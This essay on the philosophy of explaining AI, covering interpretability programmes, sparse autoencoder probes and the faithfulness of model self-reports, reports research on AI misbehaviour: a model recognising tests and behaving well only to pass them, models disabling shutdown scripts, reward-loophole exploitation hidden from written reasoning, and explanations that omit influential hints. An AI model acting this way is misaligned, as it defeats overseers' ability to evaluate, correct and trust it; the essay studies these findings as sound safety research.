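In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism, an account of the aim of science. A realist thinks that accepting a theory of electrons, which nobody has ever seen, means believing the theory. Van Fraassen thought it means believing only that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. Science may have further aims, but he insisted that truth about the unobservable is not one of them, as Mohler and Monton (2025) explain in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*. He also thought that explanations depend on context. Someone who asks "Why did Lucie get 550?" may want to know why she scored less than her neighbour or why she did not score even lower, and the two questions have different answers.

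Empirical adequacy is a demanding standard because it covers everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. How strict it is for an account of a neural network depends on what counts as observable. If only outputs count, every algorithm with the right outputs meets the standard. But researchers can record every activation, and if those count too, an adequate account is close to what a realist wants. Van Fraassen meant observable by the unaided senses, so it is debatable whether a number in a computer's memory qualifies.

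According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, the doctrine has won few converts but remains highly influential. The first objection it lists is the miracle argument, which holds that it would be a miracle if a false account predicted so well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to neural networks. Van Fraassen gave a Darwinian reply, that the surviving theories succeed because scientists discard the ones that fail. This explains why a theory has worked so far, but it gives no reason to expect the theory to work in conditions that played no part in the selection, which are the conditions that worry people who rely on AI.

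### Understanding that rests partly on falsehoods

Although Páez calls for a "pragmatic turn", he accepts that a scientific explanation has to be true, since otherwise the Ptolemaic theory, in which the planets circle the Earth, would explain their movements. He argues that opaque networks cannot meet this standard, because nobody can trace their successes and failures to particular paths through the hidden layers. So he proposes to aim for understanding instead, which he thinks can rest partly on falsehoods. Some philosophers allow this only if the central claims are true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the idealised models of science "felicitous falsehoods". Physicists, for instance, learn a great deal about gases by treating molecules as if they took up no space.

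His premise is less plausible now than when he wrote. Ameisen and colleagues have since traced such paths for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and confirmed many of them by intervening on the model. The method's failures on the other three quarters are worth reporting, but they are hardly a reason to stop asking for true explanations.

Páez's other reasons for judging explanations by their use have held up better. A physics student can hope to master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so an explanation has to suit what its users know. Páez recommends giving them a simpler model that approximates the network. This is open to Rudin's objection that a user cannot tell whether the approximation is wrong in her case.

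He does not think usefulness alone is enough. In his view, people want more from explainable AI than knowledge of what a system is for and how it behaves. He also criticizes van Fraassen's theory of explanation for lacking any objectivity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* likewise prefers a pragmatic theory, arguing that an explanation nobody understands is pointless, and concludes that the hard part is making such a theory reasonably non-subjective.

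### Explaining to whom, and for what

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system as explainable, in a given conversation, to the extent that an explainer can give an audience the information it needs to draw inferences that serve the purpose at hand. They think of understanding as an ability. A person may have memorised that hard disks store programs and that overheating breaks components, but she does not understand computers if she cannot work out why hers has stopped. Whether someone understands something also depends on the purpose. A man can truthfully say that he understands his fridge when he means that he can keep food fresh in it, and truthfully deny it when the fridge breaks down.

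Under this definition, if Lucie infers from the bank's explanation that paying on time will raise her score, and it doesn't, the explanation was bad for that purpose, however satisfied she felt. An explanation that hypnotised doctors into trusting a diagnosis would also fail, because it wouldn't enable them to infer anything. Nyrup and Robinson compare such misuses to lying, which works only because people usually mean to inform.

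Their main example is a model that a Beijing military hospital used to predict whether patients with severe brain injuries would regain consciousness. It used brain scans and a few clinical details, and it was right for 88% of patients outside its training data. Those patients included eight who recovered although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support, and the model had predicted seven of these recoveries. Its developers said it was easy to interpret and would reassure doctors and scientists about which factors mattered.

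Nyrup and Robinson would ask who needs the explanation and why, what these people have to infer, what information would let them infer it, and who should supply it. A scientist studying brain injury may want to know which brain regions influence the prediction. A doctor advising a family has more use for knowing which kinds of patients the model tends to get wrong. Nyrup and Robinson also describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Its clinicians did not care what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment was the same. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how the developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. According to Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*, Nyrup and a new group of colleagues refined the framework in 2026, drawing on research into how people interact with computers.

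Different purposes may call for different kinds of explanation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, names four:

- Diagnostic explanations identify what in a model produced a particular output. The bank's engineers would want one if they suspected that a fault had caused Lucie's score.
- Expectation explanations describe how a model behaves in general. If a model only adds up a separate contribution from each item in a file, the bank can expect that no two items will interact in surprising ways.
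- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a particular person, often by a comparison, such as the score Lucie would have received with fewer late payments.
- Role explanations justify giving the model its job. They cover who reviews its decisions, who can overrule it and whether a bank should leave lending to software at all.

Yao compares diagnosis to reading an aeroplane's flight recorder after a crash. The investigators' report also has to cover the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommend changes.

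This pluralism still requires accuracy. Yao says that we can judge whether an explanation is true separately from whether it helps someone understand, but that an explication must rest on an accurate diagnosis. Yao's examples of diagnostic methods include saliency maps and LIME. Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that some saliency maps barely depend on the network, so a method's diagnostic purpose does not guarantee that its diagnoses are accurate.

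### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now works backwards from its overall goal, which is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to turn out well. Researchers first choose an intermediate aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Since they cannot experiment on future models, they then pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models where success would convince them that they had made progress. They try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model, and develop new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to see signs of progress within about two weeks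 and to drop a project if it cannot find a task that confirms the project's insight.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers then computed a direction in its activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting this direction made the model less aware of being tested, and it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

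In its second example, DeepMind investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a setting where it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

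The team gives several reasons for the change. Models now do things worth investigating that older ones did not, such as deceiving people or recognising tests. The team was also disappointed by the ambitious programme. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, backup parts make it hard to interpret experiments that remove components, and models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools are far more complicated than models that predict one word. The team thinks that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. It is content to use the readable structure and work around the rest.

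### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders did much to persuade its team that explanations should be judged by their use. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a limited number of features, but then could not say what a smaller error meant. It learned more by testing them on a practical task. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but the probe mostly did not.

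Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the most extensive comparison. Neel Nanda, the study's senior researcher, also helped write DeepMind's announcement. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. An ordinary probe received the model's activations for the last token, while a sparse autoencoder probe received only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

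They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with one ordinary probe would be unfair, because with enough attempts one of the many will win by luck. So they imagined someone who has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation examples. They scored that choice on new examples and tested whether this person would do better with autoencoder probes added to the five methods.

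With plenty of training examples, an autoencoder probe did best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes made the average result slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since readable features ought to help most when data is poor. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer rare, or gave up to half the examples the wrong label. The autoencoder probes did not improve the average result under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, the ordinary probe usually did better.

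An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for autoencoders using the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the autoencoder probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also used a better method for applying ordinary probes to the whole text, so the apparent advantage came largely from a weak baseline.

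Autoencoders did lead to interesting discoveries. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences and often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. When three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, their majority vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. Another feature seemed to distinguish human from AI writing, but it mostly responded to punctuation. In the dataset of human and AI texts, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later made both discoveries with ordinary probes too, but the grammar feature clearly outperformed the probes on the sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled.

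These results count against one use of autoencoders. Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, and DeepMind still recommends autoencoders when nobody knows what to look for. Its researchers used them to find features that indicate whether a model has any facts about a person or place. Strengthening these features made the model invent answers or refuse to answer simple questions. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even the "true" features might not make much better probes.

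### The case for full understanding

Barez and colleagues call the opposite programme ambitious interpretability. They take their account of it from Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and wants to understand fully how networks work.

One argument for understanding models is that it separates hypotheses that behaviour cannot. A model that behaves well may have good intentions or may be waiting for a chance to misbehave. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, from which the programmer builds a picture that may be wrong. With a proper debugger, she can stop the program, inspect everything and discover several false assumptions at once.

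The second is that AGI will probably differ from current models, so a safety method has to keep working after a change that nobody can test yet. If researchers know why a method works, they can tell which changes would break it. If they don't, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings on and off until the problem disappears, without knowing when it will come back.

Gao argues that such a programme has good measures of progress, contrary to what critics say. Researchers can describe a feature in words, replace its real activity with the activity the description predicts, and check whether the model gets worse. They can test a circuit in a similar way, by swapping activations wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao regards this as room for improvement and would start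 with looser tests and tighten them.

He also points to progress. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 had 26 attention heads and left out the layers of neurons. Circuits in weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is a small part of a head. They also pass a somewhat stricter test. But the comparison favors the newer work because researchers trained those models to be readable, as Gao acknowledges.

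It is less clear whether full understanding is possible, because a large model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Even the weaker goal of being able to answer any single question about the model, given enough time, would require understanding all of it, since a confident no to "Does it ever deceive its users?" requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere. A more modest goal is to support answers better than behavioural tests can. Ambitious researchers who adopt this goal are doing much the same work as pragmatic ones, and backup heads are a problem for both groups.

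Still, Gao is right about claims that something is absent from a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. A pragmatist can show that a vector changes behaviour without examining the rest of the model, but no number of such results shows that nothing dangerous remains. Behavioural tests cannot show this either. This is a reason to keep trying for fuller understanding, but not evidence that anyone will achieve it.

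### Does success on a task show understanding?

DeepMind's critics object, more basically, that a method can succeed at a task without explaining how the model works. DeepMind accepts this risk. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss any model that lied without writing them. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real aim.

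DeepMind also replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. Success did not necessarily show understanding, because the teams also had access to training data that contained some obviously suspicious documents. DeepMind concedes that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It also suggests the simpler test of making a prediction that could fail. If a single direction controls refusal, for example, removing it should stop a model from refusing, and it does.

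Joshi and colleagues think that pragmatists still need to choose among rival accounts of a model, a realist goal that pragmatists try to avoid. They agree that success on a good task is better evidence than low reconstruction error. But that success supports conclusions about other situations only if researchers can rule out rival accounts that would also succeed on the task and fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues interpret Kantamneni and colleagues' results on unfamiliar texts as a failure to pin down the right features, so they would constrain autoencoders better rather than abandon them.

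Another critic, commenting on DeepMind's announcement, argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. DeepMind answers that some researchers should work without knowing the use in advance, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. Neither side has evidence about the right proportion. Anthropic's work on test awareness began with someone wondering what would happen, and the researchers used measurable tasks mainly to check the result.

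### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues place the two camps among six orientations, each with its own goals and standards of success. The ratings in the table are their judgements rather than measurements.

| Orientation | Aim | Standard of success | Time to pay off | Scales to large models | Resists a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that work without full understanding | Results on proxy tasks | Short | High | Medium |
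| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Faithful explanations that predict activity | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Signs of a transition that match a new mechanism | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and steering behaviour during training | Accurate forecasts, effective interventions | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
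| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between reports and mechanisms | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Using AI to find and describe mechanisms | Coverage, robustness and faithfulness | Short | Medium | Low |

The other four do not fit neatly into either camp. A researcher who follows a model through training may use a probe as an early warning, which is pragmatic, or look for a theory of why a circuit forms, which is ambitious. Researchers who build networks to be understandable pursue the ambitious goal by changing the design, though for now their work may simply be good engineering.

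The two orientations that rate low for resisting deception can both produce wrong explanations. A model that explains itself may give a plausible account unrelated to its computation, and an AI that describes thousands of features can repeat the same mistake in all of them. Barez and colleagues would use self-reports to suggest hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by intervening on the model. A pragmatist who judged self-reports by how helpful people found them would have no reason to run those tests.

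Their advice on choosing among the six sounds like Yao's. Someone who needs a safety measure soon should be pragmatic, and someone who has to guarantee that a model will never do a certain harmful thing should be ambitious.

### Can a false explanation keep working?

Pragmatists have reason to care whether an explanation is true, because a false one can fail when people use it in a new setting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature that a language model had described as "mentions of living rooms". The feature distinguished texts that contained the phrase "living room" from those that did not with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was less active on every translation than on the English, and it was not active at all on the French. The explanation was true of every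 text in the original test, but it was wrong about what the feature responds to. Someone who had described the feature as "mentions of the English phrase" could have predicted the failure.

A completely wrong explanation can also work for a while. A feature described as detecting strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Presumably the two were correlated in that dataset, and the feature would stop working on data where they weren't.

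DeepMind's explanation of the shutdown experiment has a similar limit. DeepMind proposed that Gemini was confused about priorities, and this explanation passed a test it could have failed. But the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification of priorities. DeepMind speculates that such models treat a shutdown script as another coding puzzle. If so, the confusion explanation was true of Gemini but did not apply to those Codex models.

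Even Anthropic's 8% depends on a claim about the inside of a model. For the figure to show how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, the vector must remove its awareness of tests and do little else. If the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it might have caused the misconduct it seemed to reveal. DeepMind considers this possibility but thinks it unlikely. By its account, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone. Researchers therefore have to know what each vector does before they can decide which one to trust.

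The Ptolemaic theory is the obvious counterexample, since astronomers used it to predict the planets' positions for more than a thousand years. But it was partly right. Ptolemy had the outer planets move on small circles that in effect reproduced the Earth's yearly motion, so his theory had the right periods but was wrong about what moved. Galileo later saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, which the Ptolemaic arrangement does not allow.

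An explanation that keeps working when conditions change has to be right about what the old and new conditions have in common, unless it is lucky. It can still leave out nearly everything else and use misleading terms. Continued success therefore tells a pragmatist more than a good score alone, but it establishes less than realists about algorithms want, because a steering vector may keep suppressing a behaviour whether or not "test awareness" is the right name for it. As Barez and colleagues warn, a steering vector that stops working does not raise an error. Someone who knows only that it worked last month therefore has to keep checking.

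## Explaining AI systems by their beliefs, goals and reasons

The term "test awareness" comes from the way people talk about one another. We say that a friend missed dinner because she thought it was tomorrow, or that a loan officer rejected an application because he was worried about his bonus. Some researchers explain AI systems in the same terms. They then have to say what makes such an explanation true, and they look for the answer in what the explanation predicts, in the system's history, inside the network, or in what a model writes about itself.

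### What people expect when they ask why

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand a model best are poorly suited to judge which explanations help other people.

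One of his main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, which fits van Fraassen's view that explanations depend on context. People also want only one or two of an event's possibly endless causes, and various biases influence which ones they pick. They prefer causes to statistics, so hearing that most applicants with her history default would not satisfy Lucie unless the bank also told her why they do. Finally, an explanation is part of a conversation, and what speakers include depends on what they think the listener already believes.

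Miller's findings are about the explanations people accept, which are not always true. He also reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the kind of explanation they would get from a person. People would expect this even if the agents had no beliefs or desires.

Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, used an accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian to list explanations that such a car ought to be able to give. The car might report that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, which concerns only what it perceived. A higher-level explanation adds the car's motives, such as staying in the right-hand lane because its exit was coming up. Other explanations bring in people's intentions and shared expectations.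 For example, the car might have believed that the pedestrian was giving way, or that it had the right of way and the pedestrian would expect it to drive on. Dazeley and colleagues also want a system to explain how it arrived at its explanation, so that others can check whether it is hiding the real reasons.

The accident shows why they need that last level. According to the preliminary findings they cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. With 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that the car needed emergency braking, which was not enabled. Dazeley and colleagues did not offer their list of beliefs as an account of what had happened, and any of those beliefs would have sounded reasonable to a jury.

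They also say that a program that only classifies images has no motives or desires to explain. If so, systems that have motives or desires must differ in some way from systems that don't.

### The intentional stance

You could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program. You could also assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and then ask what a sensible player would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. It works well and requires no knowledge of the program. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

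The intentional stance seems to apply too widely, since one could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place. Dennett replies that this description predicts nothing about the lectern that we could not have predicted without it. By contrast, the intentional stance makes the chess computer much easier to predict.

Dennett made the idea more precise in his essay *Real Patterns* (1991). Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white, so that listing them takes 900 binary digits. If the picture is striped apart from nine stray dots, we can describe it by stating the rule for the stripes and listing the positions of the strays. Ten binary digits are enough to number 900 positions, so the nine strays take 90 digits. Someone who ignored them would still be right about 99% of the dots. If half the dots were strays, the rule would save nothing.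 On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the list of dots, and a belief is real if ascribing it allows a shorter description of behaviour.

Newell's knowledge-level descriptions also predict a system's behavior from its goals and what it knows. Dennett's view is harder to place between realism and pragmatism. He held that people can be wrong about a system's beliefs, because the predictions can fail, but that a belief need not match any particular part of the system. He also accepted that two people might ascribe different beliefs to someone, each with a good but imperfect record of prediction, and that there might be no further fact about who was right. A realist about algorithms would want to look inside the system to settle the matter, but Dennett thought there might be nothing inside that could settle it.

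### A dispute about grammar

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply this idea to language models in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They discuss sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. GPT-2 gives the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in nearly all such cases. The processes inside the model that produce this behaviour are probably messy, and may correspond only loosely to what linguists call a grammatical subject.

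Futrell and Mahowald use an example of Dennett's to argue that grammatical subjects are real, even if the processes underneath are messy. In the example, aliens predict human behaviour perfectly from atomic physics. They know that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but not that the person wants coffee. Their theory is accurate but very cumbersome, and it leaves out what this person has in common with everyone else in the queue. Futrell and Mahowald think a theory of language without subjects would have the same fault. They also suggest that real patterns help to explain why language models work. A model that learns to predict text has to represent it compactly, and any structure that makes language easier to compress would help.

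Predicting a system's behaviour well on one set of sentences is not enough to show that the system represents grammatical subjects. A simple program that counts short sequences of words also does fairly well on parts of a standard grammar test, without representing subjects.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in a commentary printed with Futrell and Mahowald's article, agrees with most of this but wants a stricter standard. He argues that many stable statistical regularities would count as real patterns, whereas a linguistic theory describes a procedure that builds and transforms structures. He would test for the procedure with interchange interventions. If some part of the activations carries the number of the subject, replacing it with the value from a sentence with a singular subject should make the model switch from "are" to "is", and this should work across many sentences. Because a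 complicated enough map between algorithm and activations can make any network appear to implement any algorithm, he would allow only fairly simple maps, and would require the algorithm to predict what happens on unfamiliar inputs and under new interventions. He would also be interested if the network used a different procedure, because people might use it too.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, share his enthusiasm for interventions but expect less tidy answers. They point out that you believe the moon is not made of cheese, though you have probably never thought about it, so this belief is unlikely to be a single item in your head. Brains also do many of their computations approximately, so if linguistic competence required a circuit that computes a function exactly, people would not have it either.

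The two sides need each other's methods. Researchers can't run Millière's test until they have a variable such as "number of the subject" to look for, and they get such variables from patterns in behaviour. But two procedures can produce the same behaviour on every sentence tried so far and differ on the next one. Interventions can sometimes reveal this in advance, which behavioural patterns alone can't do. A few wrong predictions may not matter much to a grammarian, but they matter a great deal to someone who has ascribed a goal to a model and wants to know what it will do with more power or less supervision.

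### What makes 550 mean "high risk"

Dennett holds that what a system believes depends on what it does. Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a system's states are about depends partly on things outside the system, so they look at how the system came about and what surrounds it.

Some programs do not seem to need this. A short program might test whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5,008. When it prints that 5,009 is prime, we can see from the code why the output means that. We cannot see from SmartCredit's weights why its outputs mean what they do, and Cappelen and Dever think that researchers who search the weights for meaning are looking in the wrong place. They compare this to studying the fibres of a banknote to find out why it is valuable.

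Cappelen and Dever start from the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who has picked up the name "Feynman" in conversation can talk about Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist, because the chain of speakers leads back to him. Applied directly, this theory fails for the AI system SmartCredit, which never pointed at anything and doesn't intend to use a term as others do. Cappelen and Dever argue that pointing and intending are features of how humans happen to refer to things. They look for a version of the theory abstract enough for an AI system to satisfy, but not so abstract that any connection to the world would count as reference.

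They propose that, for SmartCredit, training takes the place of the naming ceremony. A scoring function rewarded outputs that matched the "high risk" and "low risk" labels on the old cases. That history ties the output to the property of being high risk, so an output of 550 means that Lucie is a poor credit risk.

It is harder to say exactly which property the history picks out. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of old cases by whether the borrowers defaulted, but gets three wrong. The output means "high risk, or one of those three people" if it means whatever the cases with the same label really have in common, but just "high risk" if it means what Pat intended. Pat might also invent some applicants to get more data. There is no fact about whether an invented person would have defaulted, so perhaps the output means only "someone Pat would consider high risk".

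This matters for Lucie because SmartCredit learned from scores that human credit assessors gave. Her score of 550 might mean that she is likely to default, or only that an assessor would have given her a low score. If the assessors were prejudiced against people like her, an assessor could give her a low score even though she is unlikely to default.

The scoring function raises a similar problem. Suppose SmartCredit gives a borrower who later defaults a 1% chance of being high risk. A common measure called the Brier score adds the squared errors for the two categories, which gives a penalty of 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96. An estimate of 0.1% would have raised the penalty only to about 2.00. Log-loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, would rise from 2 to 3 (in base 10), so it penalizes extreme mistakes much more. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if bitcoin speculators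 are especially hard to assess, a network trained with one measure might end up with an output that means "high risk", and a network trained with the other might end up with one that means "a bitcoin speculator, or high risk".

Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by adapting a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In one example, Alex thinks he can read character from faces, looks at Bea, and wrongly concludes that she has three traits. Somebody in New Zealand does have all three. Alex is obviously talking about Bea, although more of his beliefs would be true if he were talking about that stranger. Williamson explains this by saying that Alex at least knows that Bea is in front of him, and that we should interpret people in the way that credits them with the most knowledge. Cappelen and Dever apply the principle to the interpreter's knowledge instead, so the best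 theory of what SmartCredit's output means is the one that lets the people who use it learn the most.

As a result, the meaning of 550 can depend on how many speculators apply to the bank and whether the bank lends to them. The same output could mean different things at two banks with identical copies of SmartCredit. Cappelen and Dever accept that how people use a system helps to fix its content, and they call their proposal a schematic starting point. They doubt that many of the harder cases have an answer until people settle on a practice.

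The stop sign detector is a problem for any such theory, because its training might have made it about the obscure property S rather than stop signs. If so, it makes no mistake when it fails to flag a stop sign with tape on it, because that sign lacks S. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a misclassification assumes that the detector is about stop signs. Their theory can justify the assumption, since people labelled the photographs by whether they showed stop signs, and a driver can learn something from a message about stop signs but nothing from one about S. Alfred, the sceptic, could reply that the detector has failed because it did not do what he built it to do, but he would then also be judging it by a fact about its history.

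All this concerns only the output. Cappelen and Dever admit that they haven't explained the reasoning that may have led to Lucie's score, but they argue against looking for it in the system's computations. People have always justified their decisions to one another without knowing anything about the computations in their brains, so such knowledge can't be necessary for giving reasons.

That is true of justifying a decision, but Lucie also wants to know what caused it. Cappelen and Dever give an example of the difference. Preventing childhood obesity is a good reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, but a particular government may have done so because its legislators own shares in bottled water companies. SmartCredit can't offer either kind of reason. A language model can produce a fluent reason on request, but we then have to ask whether it justifies the decision or explains what caused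 it.

### Do models' explanations match what influenced them?

People are not very good at identifying the reasons for their own choices. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers chose among four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and never mentioned position.

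Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 kinds of reasoning question and had the models write out their reasoning before answering. Some prompts hinted at an answer, either by starting with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A or by including a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models often followed the hint and wrote plausible arguments for the wrong option, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported an answer the hint had encouraged, and only one mentioned the hint.

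This test is convincing because it compares the model's behavior with and without the hint. The researchers had added the hint themselves, so they knew it had made the difference. A reader who saw only the model's reasoning would have had no reason to suspect this.

Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

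They also trained models in settings with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so reading the reasoning would rarely have revealed the cheating.

These tests of behaviour can still only show that an explanation leaves something out, not what happened instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, checked one explanation against a model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced the calculation with attribution graphs. One path estimated the rough size of the total, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding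 the tens. This is the method taught in schools, which the model had presumably learned to describe from people's written explanations of their sums. Its training had not required the description to match its own method.

We would expect false explanations of this sort from a system that learned to calculate and to talk about calculating from different examples, so they are not evidence that the model wants to deceive anyone. The results also don't show that written reasoning is useless. If a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to use what it writes, and a monitor can then learn something from it. But a hint that reveals the answer requires no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything down.

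### Training models to report on themselves

If models describe themselves badly because nobody has taught them to do it well, training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used interpretability methods to establish facts about a model, such as what a feature responds to and which words in a prompt affect the answer, then trained models on tens of thousands of examples to state such facts in plain language. The trained models could also answer some questions of a kind not included in their training. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

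Training can't make the model's reports more accurate than the methods that supply the target answers. If an interpretability method gives a feature the wrong name, the model learns to repeat that name.

Lindsey (2025) avoided the problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the fact that the model was to report. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model with no special training for the task, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 runs with nothing added, so its correct reports were not guesses.

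OpenAI took a more practical approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a second text after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for being honest, and an admission did not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it does not mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour. In a confession, the model also reports only whether it broke a rule, which a grader can often check by reading the answer, and not which computation led it to do so.

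A model may also have an ability that it can't report accurately. Elliot Murphy and colleagues, in another commentary on the linguists' article, say that language models have judged a string of nonsense beginning "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen" to be grammatical. They take this as evidence against the claim that the models have learned grammar. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar than to write grammatical sentences. A formal grammar could describe a speaker's knowledge perfectly and still be unable to answer questions. If they are right, a model's claims about itself, whether correct or mistaken, are weak evidence about its abilities.

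### Human words for systems that are not human

Murphy and colleagues also object to words such as "learning" and "reasoning", which they call wishful mnemonics. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976 for labels that credit a program with what its author hopes it does, such as the name "understand" for a routine that may not understand anything.

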